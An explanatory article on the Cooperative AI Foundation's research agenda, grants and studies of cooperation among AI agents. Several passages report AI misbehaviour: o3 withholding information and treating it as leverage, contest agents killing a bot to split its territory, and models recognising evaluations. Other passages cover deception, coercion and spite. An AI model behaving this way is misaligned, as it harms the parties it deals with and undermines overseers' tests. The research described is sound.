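# The Cooperative AI Foundation's research priorities for cooperation among AI agents

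## Where the foundation's priorities come from

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a charity that funds research on how artificial intelligence (AI) systems cooperate with one another and how they can help people cooperate. It began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the philanthropic funder Macroscopic Ventures, according to the foundation's 2026 job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*. The funder has changed its name. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *Cooperative AI Foundation* (2023), lists it as Polaris, formerly the Center on Emerging Risk Research.

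The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) says on its website that its mission is to support research that improves the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI, for everyone's benefit. CAIF defines cooperative intelligence as the skills that promote cooperation between people, machines or organisations, but acknowledges that researchers have not yet fully defined those skills. It uses "advanced AI" to mean today's leading systems and the powerful ones it expects over the next 10 to 20 years, together with the people and organisations around them.

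CAIF's work falls mainly under three priorities. It wants researchers to evaluate the capabilities and propensities of AI agents that matter for cooperation, meaning what the agents can do and tend to do. It also wants incentives that lead self-interested agents to cooperate, and AI that helps people cooperate with each other. An agent is any party that makes choices in pursuit of a goal, and an AI agent is a program that does so, often on behalf of a person or firm. The ideas behind these priorities come largely from a 2020 paper, and a small game illustrates the problem it addresses.

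### Faithful agents in a social dilemma

Most dealings between people or organisations are mixed-motive, meaning the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A buyer and a seller both want a sale, but at different prices. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive setting in which each party gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The textbook case is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two users, A and B, each send an AI agent to get an appointment from the same overloaded booking service. An agent can cooperate by sending requests at a modest rate or defect by flooding the service. The table shows the benefit to each user, with A's number first.

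| | B's agent cooperates | B's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A's agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B's agent holds back, A gets 3 from holding back too and 5 from flooding. If B's agent floods, A gets 0 from holding back and 1 from flooding. Flooding is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both agents flood, and each user gets 1 instead of the 3 each would have gotten if both agents had held back. That outcome is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own.

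Each agent served its own user as well as it could, and a more faithful agent would only defect more reliably. This result depends on the agents meeting only once, being unable to make binding promises, and having users who each care only about their own benefit. If each user valued the other's benefit at more than two thirds of their own, for instance, cooperating would be the better choice whatever the other agent did. Much of the research that CAIF funds is meant to loosen at least one of these conditions.

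### The 2020 agenda

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI researchers treat problems of cooperation as a field of their own. Its eight authors worked at DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the University of Waterloo, and they prepared the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. They defined cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They wanted a narrow definition so that people would not use the term for anything beneficial.

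They complained that the most celebrated research on interacting agents had focused on games that leave no room for cooperation, such as chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. Researchers had good reason to favor two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because they can compute a solution efficiently and it comes with a worst-case guarantee. But pure conflict is only one end of the range of possible interactions. At the other end is pure common interest, where whatever helps one party helps the rest. Most of the range lies between the two and involves mixed motives.

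The paper uses a catalogue of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each to show that pure conflict is a small part of the range. The overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest. The paper also counts citations. Of the references to multi-agent work in papers on machine learning and reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards for what it does), around 10–15% went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. Neither count is strong evidence, because the catalogue does not show which games come up in life, and the citation count relies on sorting papers by keyword, which the paper calls a rough proxy. Together they support the modest claim that machine learning had given pure conflict more attention than neighbouring fields had.

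Cooperation problems also differ in who is involved, which may be people, machines, organisations or a mixture. A researcher may try to make one individual better at cooperating, or take the perspective of a planner who adjusts the rules for a whole population.

Most of the paper concerns four capabilities, which Dafoe and colleagues introduce through simple games in which players do badly without them. To illustrate **understanding**, they imagine two researchers choosing between problems C and D. One strictly prefers C, while the other is happy with either as long as they work together. If the second doesn't know the first's preference, she may pick D, and both lose.

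**Communication** matters when knowing the payoffs is not enough for agents to coordinate. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone does worse than one who hunts a hare. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Saying "stag" can settle which one they reach, because a speaker who expects to be believed does best by hunting stag. Talk is much less effective when interests conflict. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, so a driver who hears "I'm going straight" may pretend not to have heard.

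**Commitment** is the ability to make a credible promise or threat. Players in the prisoner's dilemma need it because they already know everything relevant and talking changes nothing. Suppose A's agent can bind itself to cooperate if and only if B's agent does. B's agent then gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. The promise has to be conditional, because if A's agent had promised to cooperate regardless, B's agent would have defected and gotten 5.

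**Institutions** are the rules, norms and organisations that structure cooperation, often by changing the game. One way to change it is to link each round to the next. If each agent cooperates until the other defects and then always defects, the payoffs in the table give a defector 5 once and 1 in every later round, while an agent that keeps cooperating gets 3 every round. Cooperation can then last if the chance of another round is at least one half. Courts, reputation systems and voting rules are more formal institutions.

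"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" also describes how this research could do harm. Agents that cooperate well can harm people outside their group, as when firms fix prices or criminals build reputation systems for hidden markets. The same skills can also be used for coercion. Understanding people reveals their weak points, communicating credibly helps a liar, and being able to make commitments makes threats credible as well as promises. Cooperation can itself depend on coercion, since a contract works partly because each party accepts punishment for breaking it. It may therefore be hard to train agents to cooperate without also training them to coerce.

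Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative competence tend to leave people better off. They argue that cooperation by definition helps those who take part, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when all sides have them. They add that in biological and cultural evolution, larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller, rivalrous ones. However, gains in coercive skill cancel out only if they are evenly spread, and Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that this argument holds best for coercion that moves wealth around without destroying anything. They also say that competition between groups plausibly drove the evolution of larger cooperative structures, so the groups that succeeded may have been good at coercion as well.

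### From four capabilities to three priorities

CAIF's priorities fit this scheme fairly well, though not one to one. The first priority, evaluation, suits understanding, communication and commitment because agents can be better or worse at them. Dafoe and colleagues had asked for training environments in which such capabilities are measurable and crucial to success, and had wondered whether researchers could test an agent's disposition to coerce. Commitment and institutions relate to the second priority, incentives, which contracts and other mechanisms can change. The third priority, AI that helps people cooperate, takes up the planner's standpoint and the interest Dafoe and colleagues had in tools such as machine translation and algorithms for group decisions.

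CAIF's priorities follow *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) least closely on propensities. *Open Problems* took agents' fundamental preferences as given and left shaping them to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. CAIF now funds work on how training might give agents goals such as spite, which treats preferences as something to measure and change.

Some of this lineage is documented. The abstract of the 2020 paper links to cooperativeAI.com, which is now CAIF's website. CAIF lists five of the paper's eight authors as trustees (Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel) or advisors (Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson). A 2021 commentary in *Nature*, *Cooperative AI: Machines must learn to find common ground*, made the case to a wider readership. Four of its six authors are CAIF trustees (Dafoe, Graepel, Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz), and a fifth,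 Larson, is an advisor. CAIF cited both publications in its 2026 call for proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. The pairing of particular capabilities with particular priorities, however, is inferred from their content.

### What CAIF will pay for

CAIF weighs research by its importance, neglectedness and tractability, as do a growing number of philanthropic funders. Importance depends on whether a result is likely to make AI systems more cooperative, so even a landmark result in its own discipline may rank low. Neglectedness depends on whether someone else would do the work anyway, so problems that several groups are already competing to solve rank low, as does anything with commercial value. Tractability is how readily researchers can make progress in the area.

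The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) adds a rule, differential progress, that addresses concerns raised in the 2020 paper "Open Problems in Cooperative AI". It wants to advance capabilities that raise welfare across a wide range of settings faster than dual-use capabilities, which can serve cooperation or harm. The rule is hard to apply because CAIF's own examples of dual use, understanding other agents and commitment, are two of the field's four core capabilities. Understanding other agents also helps with deception, and commitment also backs coercive threats. Dafoe and colleagues offered some ideas in the 2020 paper for identifying the safer capabilities. They conjectured that cheap talk, meaning messages that use no resources and bind nobody, may favour cooperation, because a listener who gains nothing from it can stop listening. They also asked whether commitments that need every party's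 consent, as contracts do, may be safer than those an agent can make alone.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for proposals, *Research Grants 2025*, set narrower limits. CAIF believes the most important failures of cooperation occur between agents with different objectives, so it is much less likely to rate work on fully shared goals as having high impact. It generally does not consider research on aligning one AI agent with one person. The 2020 paper makes the same division between "vertical" problems, where an agent serves a single principal (the party it acts for), and "horizontal" problems among several principals. The booking agents show why this division makes sense for a funder like CAIF. Both were perfectly aligned with their users, and each user still ended with 1.

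CAIF also looks for very large-scale benefits and for findings that will hold for future systems. This counts against studies that rely on temporary features of today's models or on very restrictive assumptions. CAIF named coordination between autonomous vehicles as an example of an application too narrow to excite it, although self-driving cars were the opening illustration in the 2020 paper.

In its 2025 call for proposals, CAIF gave especially high priority to evaluating cooperation-relevant capabilities and cooperation-relevant propensities. Every proposal had to fit at least one area on its list of research areas. CAIF gave two examples of work with the scale of impact it wanted: AI tools that could help vast populations make collective decisions, and technical research on avoiding the most severe conflicts involving AI systems.

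Such detail was new, and it followed a disappointing year. *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, a December 2024 post by the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes the results of the 2024 call. The foundation had kept the scope as inclusive as possible and run four rounds. A large majority of the proposals were out of scope, and many of the rest did not match its priorities. It funded three, for about GBP 660,000 in total, while two more worth about GBP 170,000 awaited revision. That was less than half of what it had budgeted for grants that year. It approved no proposals without conditions or revisions.

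CAIF attributed the mismatch to its own failure to explain what cooperative AI is and which work it valued most. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but equally consistent with a young field in which few people were ready to do the work, which a clearer call alone could not fix.

CAIF's remedy combined the list of specific areas with a new application procedure. Applicants now sent a pre-proposal of up to two pages, and only the best went on to a full proposal. Reviewers commented during the process, and applicants could respond. CAIF cut the rounds from four a year to two and shifted final recommendations from outside advisors to its own staff, who could learn from one round to the next. It knowingly accepted a greater risk of rejecting a good idea early. It also opened a track for early-career researchers, with grants of up to GBP 100,000.

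### Grants made and changes under way

CAIF's two published lists name 17 grants in all. The first list has 12, ranging from GBP 10,000 for a project at University College London to USD 500,000 each for a project at Stanford and the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024). The lab, which develops game theory suited to advanced AI agents, received CAIF's first major grant. In an early announcement, CAIF reported that the Center on Emerging Risk Research would provide another $3 million for the lab. In July 2025, CAIF added five grants and mentioned four more that it had made that year but not yet published, which brought the total to at least 21 (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025). CAIF's blog index includes a newer version of the list, dated 20 April 2026.

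One of the 17 fits none of the three priorities. CAIF gave the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) 373,000 Swedish kronor in 2025 for a scoping study of the risks that interactions between AI agents may pose to international peace and security. The study, which doesn't involve testing agents or building mechanisms, aims to raise awareness among diplomats and inform a possible follow-up project on how governments might handle those risks together.

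The grant does fit a concern with danger that had become more prominent in CAIF's work. In February 2025 CAIF published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a long report by its research director Lewis Hammond and colleagues. They sort failures into three main types, based on what the agents want and what people want from them. Agents that share a goal may fail to coordinate, agents with differing goals may end in conflict, and agents may collude where people want them to compete. Collusion had been treated in the 2020 paper as a side effect of success. The report also lists seven factors that can cause these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment problems, multi-agent security, and emergent agency, where a group of agents shows goals or abilities that no member has alone.

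That report was one of three papers behind the largest call CAIF has joined. In June 2026, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, it announced a fund of up to $10 million with those partners and with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. (ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British government funder.) Single projects can receive up to $1 million, whereas CAIF's median grant as of the 2025 call was close to GBP 150,000. The four areas differ from the earlier priorities:

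- sandboxes and testbeds, such as simulated marketplaces, in which to study agents safely;
- the science of agent networks, including how collective capabilities emerge and how networks fail;
- infrastructure for agents, meaning the protocols for identity, reputation and commitment;
- oversight and control of agent populations already in use.

The first area still includes evaluation, and the third includes some of the work on incentives. AI that helps people cooperate has no separate area. The partners focus on ecosystems of agents deployed by many different actors, and they aim more to understand and control the risks than to make any one agent a better cooperator. They expected to name the recipients in autumn 2026, but as of 26 October CAIF had not announced any awards on its blog.

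CAIF still supports individual researchers directly. Its newest programme, the *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, is open until 20 December 2026. It offers each student $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, but does not cover tuition or provide a living stipend.

The priorities may change soon. When CAIF advertised for its first chief executive in 2026, it wrote that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than it had expected, and that its research priorities and even its basic understanding of cooperative AI "may need to evolve". In September, *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced the appointment of Brigit Goebelbecker, previously a strategy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, with a start date of October 2026.

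## Measuring what AI agents can do and tend to do

To predict whether an AI agent will cooperate, a tester needs to know its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). Suppose an agent is selling a used machine it knows is faulty. The tester could measure its capability to deceive by telling it to convince buyers that the machine works and counting how many believe it. To measure its propensity to deceive, the tester would ask it only to get a good price and count how often it lies anyway. An agent that lies well, but only when told to, is dangerous only if its user wants to deceive people. An agent that lies at every chance but fools no buyers does little harm until a later version gets better at lying.

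The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) treats capabilities and propensities as separate research areas. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, it asks researchers to define the capabilities that matter, measure them in leading systems and find out how they arise. It also asks for research on how cooperation changes when one agent is far more capable than another. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, it asks researchers to define, measure and find the origins of propensities such as spite, vengefulness and attachment to a particular idea of fairness, and to study whether a propensity survives further training.

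A definition of deception has to settle whether the seller deceives by keeping quiet about the fault. Research on causes would look for what in training made the agent lie, and CAIF expects to fund such research only if it aims at general conclusions. A robustness test would train an honest seller further with rewards for higher prices and check whether it stayed honest.

### Cooperative but not exploitable

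CAIF distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, and the booking agents from the previous section show why. If two of them play ten rounds with the same payoffs, an agent that always holds back earns 0 against one that always floods, which earns 50. An agent playing tit for tat, which holds back first and then copies the other's last move, earns 9 against the flooder's 14. Two agents that always hold back earn 30 each when they meet, as do two tit-for-tat players, so a tester who observed either type only with cooperative partners would give both a perfect score.

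Others can exploit an agent that cooperates unconditionally, profiting from its cooperation without returning it. CAIF objects that hardly anyone would deploy such an agent, and wants propensities that produce mutual benefit even when exploiters are present.

Some newer tests take this into account. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of social behaviour in mixed-motive games, separately measures how often an agent cooperates, retaliates after a defection and returns to cooperation. These measures distinguish the unconditional cooperator, which never retaliates, from tit for tat. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) counts excessive accommodation as a failure of cooperativeness, alongside refusal to coordinate. In one of its settings, an advertising agent can fail by refusing to share tools with a partner team, or by taking on the partner's work at the expense of its own targets.

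Dual-use capabilities cause a different scoring problem, because a test that simply added up skills such as making credible commitments would give high marks to an agent that is good at blackmail. CAIF is therefore especially likely to fund measures that separate desirable uses of a capability from undesirable ones. Propensities can also be helpful or harmful depending on the setting. For example, a readiness to punish may deter cheats or prolong a feud.

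### The case against simulated dilemmas

Researchers have often tested language models with the prisoner's dilemma or similar games. Cecilia Elena Tilli, the Cooperative AI Foundation's associate director for research and grants, argued in November 2025 that more of these tests are unlikely to help. She raises four problems in the foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*.

One problem is that the games are too simple to tell us much about real settings. Making them more complex doesn't solve this, because a poor result may then reflect weak reasoning rather than a tendency not to cooperate. Models' choices also depend heavily on how a game is framed, even when the payoffs stay the same, and the famous games are probably in their training data. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) raises a similar doubt about negotiation simulations.

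Tilli also thought that the models of the time were not very strategic. An agent that cooperates because it hasn't noticed that it would benefit from defecting may stop cooperating once it becomes more competent, so its good behaviour gives false reassurance. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

Her alternative has two parts. Researchers would measure how far an agent has a given property, using many different tasks, and would separately study how that property changes the outcome when agents interact. As an example of the latter she cites an experiment by Piatti and colleagues (2024), in which agents sharing a resource used it more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did. Participants in a 2025 CAIF retreat helped her draw up a list of properties in five clusters:

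- **Motivational drivers**, such as whether the agent prefers others to end up worse off than itself.
- **Modelling itself and others**, such as whether it can predict how another agent will respond.
- **Communication and commitments**, such as whether it keeps a promise that has become costly.
- **Normative behaviour**, such as whether it penalises others for breaking a shared rule.
- **Strategic behaviour**, such as whether it looks for changes that would help someone and hurt nobody.

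Tilli does not claim that all these properties are desirable. She acknowledges that the approach may be sensitive to how researchers define them, and that neglecting an important property could make earlier analysis obsolete. She therefore still sees a use for simulations, to check whether agents with known properties interact as predicted. A later version of the argument, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds properties that appear only when agents interact, which would be hard to study without simulation.

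According to Tilli, the propensities of current models come mainly from fine-tuning them to be helpful and harmless. A good score today is therefore weak evidence of how future agents will behave if companies train them for other purposes.

### Experiments from 2026

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tests whether models' behaviour in simple games predicts how they perform outside them. In the study, 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download, played six games from behavioural economics. In one, the O-Ring game, two groups of five players draw on a shared pool to raise the quality of their own work. A group's output depends on the product of its members' quality scores, so one very low score ruins it, but everything a player draws leaves less for the rest. The same models then worked in four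 teams of two or three agents that analysed a dataset and wrote a scientific report, drawing on a shared budget for computation.

Models that drew more from the O-Ring pool later produced reports that were less accurate, less complete and of lower quality. This pattern held after Kumar and colleagues controlled for model size and scores on three standard benchmarks. Models that drew one standard deviation more scored 0.23 lower on completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.02 lower on accuracy.

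The results from the other games were more mixed. In Weakest-Link, the lowest effort that any player makes limits what everyone earns. Models that made more effort in this game wrote reports that were more accurate but less complete and of lower quality. Models that took more from a common resource wrote reports that were less accurate but of higher quality. So behaviour in the games is related to behaviour elsewhere, but there is no sign of a single cooperativeness trait that improves everything.

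The evidence is also weaker than 17,388 simulated runs would suggest, because a model's record in the games is the same for all its runs. The comparison is therefore among only 41 models, and the regression uses eleven characteristics of each to explain how they differ. Kumar and colleagues describe the result as a predictive association and do not claim causation. The agents in the science task were all working towards the same report, while CAIF cares most about agents with different objectives. The games do have the advantage of speed, since a run through all six took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one run of the science task.

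*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested cooperation without a social dilemma. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed to collect four pieces to complete a task. Agents could send a piece without penalty and keep their own copy, and all were instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. Agents that just asked, shared and submitted completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many, while the less capable o3-mini completed 50% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%.

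To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time:

| Share of the maximum achieved | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do everything themselves | 17% | 31% |
| System answers all requests for them | 95% | 26% |
| System makes all requests for them | 15% | 86% |

When o3 could count on getting answers, it did nearly all the work available, so it was able to ask and submit. Its problem was a low propensity to share. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but lacked the capability to do the rest of the job well. The two models would have looked alike from the first row alone.

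The separation isn't perfect. In the ordinary condition, o3-mini answered 95% of the requests it received, yet its output fell from 50% to 17% of the maximum when the system made the requests automatically. Unwillingness to share cannot easily explain this drop. The number of requests may have overwhelmed the model.

These results support parts of Tilli's argument and complicate others. About 39% of o3's private reasoning entries contained language about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it wrote of bargaining chips although there was no market. Framing evidently matters, even when the model supplies it. But o3 was acting strategically in a setting where strategy had no use, and only a simulation revealed its failure. Yadav and colleagues also found almost no correlation between general capability and performance, but eight models, all from 2025, are too few to show whether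 one exists.

Both studies come close to the method Tilli recommends, since they isolate particular behaviours and then examine their consequences. Neither solves the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. Tilli cites five papers from 2024 and 2025 on this, including Needham and colleagues' *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. A game whose prompt spells out the payoffs is easy to recognise as a test, and so is an exchange of numbered pieces of information. The science task looks more like ordinary work, so a link between it and the games is more valuable than agreement among several games would be.

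### Two contests

CAIF had backed large simulations before Tilli wrote her critique. The first was the 2023 Melting Pot contest, which it supported with a $134,175 grant to Dylan Hadfield-Menell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to CAIF, the contest drew 672 submissions from 117 teams.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which teams entered agents for four game worlds. Most teams started from a reinforcement learning program the organisers provided. In one world, Clean Up, a group does well only if its members spend some of their time cleaning instead of collecting rewards. The organisers then put each team's agents among unfamiliar bots. The agents had to keep cooperation stable when they were the majority and strangers arrived, and adapt to the strangers' ways when they were the minority. The final test had 51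 scenarios the teams had not seen. Eight of the 23 finalist teams beat the best existing baseline.

The winning team wrote a separate set of fixed rules for each world, including a way to tell its own agents from the bots, rather than training a cooperative agent. High-scoring teams often left the bots badly off. In one recording, two agents from the same team killed the only bot and then divided its territory between them.

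The scoring made this possible because it counted only the average return of the team's own agents, although Trivedi and colleagues had defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. They had chosen scenarios in which an agent could do well while helping others, but it didn't have to help others to do well. In hindsight, they recommended using several measures of welfare and a ranking that prevents teams from winning by doing very well in only a few worlds.

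In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the entries. They labelled each scenario with the social abilities it seemed to require, then inferred each entry's abilities from the scenarios in which it scored well. The top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that required none of these abilities, and some lower-ranked entries appeared to be better cooperators.

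The 2024 Concordia contest switched to agents that interact in language. Its five worlds included merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike and two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders. All teams had to use the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote only the surrounding code for functions such as memory and planning. The organisers scored agents in scenarios where doing well was supposed to depend on finding mutual gains, a closer match to what they wanted to measure. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* reports 197 participants, 878 submission attempts and 25 teams in the final evaluation.

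The average score was 0.426 out of a theoretical maximum of 1. CAIF reported that 15 entries beat its highest baseline, but Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, found that only five did significantly better than a simple "rational agent". Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was also the main skill that set the best entries apart from the rational agent. But every world except haggling carried the persuasion label, so the lower scores on persuasion could reflect either a lack of persuasive skill or haggling being easier. Persuasion can also be used for good or harm, so a contest that rewards it may not favour the kindest agents.

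Several participants told the organisers that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, which suggests overfitting. Smith and colleagues list this among the study's limitations, along with the use of a single model and only 14 final scenarios. The results show how well one small model from 2024 could perform with clever scaffolding, but they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

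Contests can also reward bad behaviour through their rankings. In July 2026 Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Suppose a player can secretly make its opponent lose 100 points but gains nothing directly. The player has a reason to do this if prizes depend on rank rather than points, because the opponent may drop below it in the table. The player may even be willing to give up a few of its own points to do it.

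Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two groups at random, having each entrant play only against the other group, and ranking entrants only within their own group. Nobody then gains by hurting an opponent. However, each entrant meets about half as many opponents, which makes the ranking less reliable, and outsiders may still combine the two tables and declare an overall winner. He guesses that spite matters little in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, where entrants can rarely hurt an opponent at little loss to themselves, and more in complex games.

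His fix suits the last stage of Concordia, in which the leading entries played one another. It would not have worked for Melting Pot, where the victims were the organisers' bots, which were not ranked. The remedy there was to count the bots' welfare in the score.

### Grants for measuring particular traits

CAIF has made eight grants for the kinds of work in this section, including the Melting Pot grant. Six of the eight are in dollars and total $1,706,255. CAIF's first grants list and its 2025 additions describe the seven grants other than Melting Pot as follows.

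| Recipients | Sum | Years | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | USD 500,000 | 2024–2025 | How people judge whether an agent helped or hindered |
| Natasha Jaques, University of Washington, and Sergey Levine, Berkeley | USD 450,000 | 2023–2025 | Cooperation and negotiation by language models |
| Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman, Michigan | USD 347,424 | 2024–2026 | Standard measures of cooperativeness |
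| Eugene Vinitsky, New York University | USD 150,974 | 2024–2025 | Adapting quickly to new partners |
| Joseph Halpern, Cornell | USD 123,682 | 2023–2025 | Definitions of individual and shared intention |
| Sophia Hatz, Uppsala | SEK 639,830 | 2025–2026 | Measures of coercive capability |
| Mia Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | GBP 74,344 | 2025–2026 | How training gives rise to goals such as spite |

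Two of the projects deal with what a tester should count as cooperation. Halpern wants a definition of intention that covers groups, since agents pursuing a joint aim need beliefs about what the others intend. He also plans to study how agents could signal their intentions and reward or punish each other for how reliable those signals are. Gerstenberg and Sadigh show people scenes in which agents affect one another and ask what happened. They expect the answers to depend on whether an agent's action changed the outcome and on what it revealed about the agent's intentions. If they are right, the results of a test based only on outcomes will sometimes differ from human judgement, for example when an agent helps by accident.

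Chakraborty and Wellman nevertheless focus on outcomes because they want their measures to reflect that an agent may care about others and still be too unimaginative or incompetent to help them. Their approach differs considerably from Tilli's, which takes one property at a time. Jaques and Levine are closer to Tilli. Their planned benchmark would have models converse with people and would measure negotiation, deception, moral reasoning and the modelling of other agents.

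Vinitsky's project addresses exploitability. His agent is meant to learn the habits of unfamiliar partners from a few encounters and to favor strategies with short descriptions, which should be easier to learn and coordinate on. He plans to test whether it can form stable coalitions that benefit their members and withstand partners who try to exploit it, using Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy.

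Hatz addresses dual use directly. Her aim is to measure the capabilities that make coercion effective and to model how risk grows with them.

Taylor's project studies where models' propensities come from. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines spite as a preference for frustrating others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. Taylor asks whether a model is more likely to adopt such a goal during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contained more examples of behaviour consistent with that goal. If so, developers could make spite less likely by changing the earlier data.

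## Making cooperation pay for self-interested agents

Taylor's project might show developers how to train less spiteful models, but some may choose not to. CAIF's second priority is to make cooperation the better choice even for agents that care only about their own goals. CAIF's *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents* excludes research in which agents share rewards and research that depends on controlling how every agent is built or trained.

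CAIF is especially interested in three properties of methods that agents use on one another. If everyone adopts the method, the outcome should have high welfare and be an equilibrium. The method should also be robust when some agents don't adopt it. Unconditional cooperation has only the first property, since others can exploit it, while constant defection has only the other two.

CAIF also distinguishes incentives that agents give each other, such as payments or punishments, from incentives set by a central designer, such as the owner of an online marketplace. A designer can change the rules for everyone, but needs control over the environment. *Cooperative Infrastructure*, part of CAIF's online course, warns that such a designer may not exist or may not want to promote cooperation. Applicants who propose a central mechanism therefore strengthen their case by naming an institution that could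 run it.

### Contracts, repetition and mediation in numbers

Suppose the two booking agents sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2.5. The payoffs become:

| | B's agent cooperates | B's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **A's agent defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 2 has this effect, because without the contract an agent gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates, and only 1 if the other defects. The contract creates no new wealth, and if both agents keep to it, no money changes hands. But it works only if both agents sign it, someone enforces it, and one agent can transfer benefits to the other.

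Repeated interaction can sustain cooperation without an enforcer. If each booking agent punishes any defection forever, the agents can keep cooperating as long as the chance δ of another round is at least one half. At that threshold, the expected number of later rounds, δ/(1 − δ), is 1, so a defector gains 2 at once and expects to lose 2 later. The same threshold applies if the game never ends but agents value each round at δ times the one before.

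This strategy is also fairly robust, since against a constant defector it loses only 1, in the first round. However, two agents that always defect are still in equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. The punishment is also permanent, so a single mistake ends cooperation.

A mediator offers to act on the agents' behalf. It cooperates for both if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating is then never the worse choice. An agent that delegates gets a payoff of 3 instead of at most 1 if the other agent delegates too, and otherwise does as well as it would by defecting.

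### Opponent shaping

Some agents keep learning while they interact, so what one does affects what the other learns. Opponent shaping is learning that takes this into account. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA. Let *a* stand for the adjustable numbers that determine the first agent's behaviour and *b* for the second's, and let V₁ and V₂ be the total rewards they expect. The method works as follows:

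1. An ordinary, "naive" learner treats *b* as fixed and changes *a* in the direction that raises its own reward. The change is α ∂V₁/∂a, where α is the size of its learning step.
2. A LOLA learner expects the other agent to take a naive step of its own, Δb = η ∂V₂/∂b, where η is that agent's step size.
3. It therefore tries to raise V₁(a, b + Δb), its reward after the other has learned. For small steps this is roughly V₁(a, b) + Δb · ∂V₁/∂b.
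4. Because Δb depends on *a*, the update gains a second term. The full change in *a* is α ∂V₁/∂a + αη (∂V₁/∂b)(∂²V₂/∂a∂b).

The second term multiplies the first agent's potential benefit from a change in the other's behaviour by the first agent's influence over the direction of that change. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) points out that a learner can both anticipate the other's step and shape it. The formula above includes only the shaping effect.

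To illustrate this with the booking agents, suppose B's agent cooperates with probability q in each round. A's agent cooperates with probability r after B's agent has cooperated, and always defects after it has defected. Over many rounds, A's agent averages 1 + 4q − rq − rq² per round and B's agent averages 1 − q + 4rq − rq².

Let r be 0.5 and q be 0.1. Raising r lowers the payoff of A's agent by 0.11 per unit at first, so a naive learner would reciprocate less. But A's agent would gain 3.4 per unit of extra cooperation from B's agent, and each unit of r adds 3.8 to B's incentive to cooperate. If B's step size is 0.1, the shaping term is 0.1 × 3.4 × 3.8, or about 1.29. This is much larger than the 0.11 loss, so a LOLA learner reciprocates more, and B's agent learns that cooperating raises its payoff.

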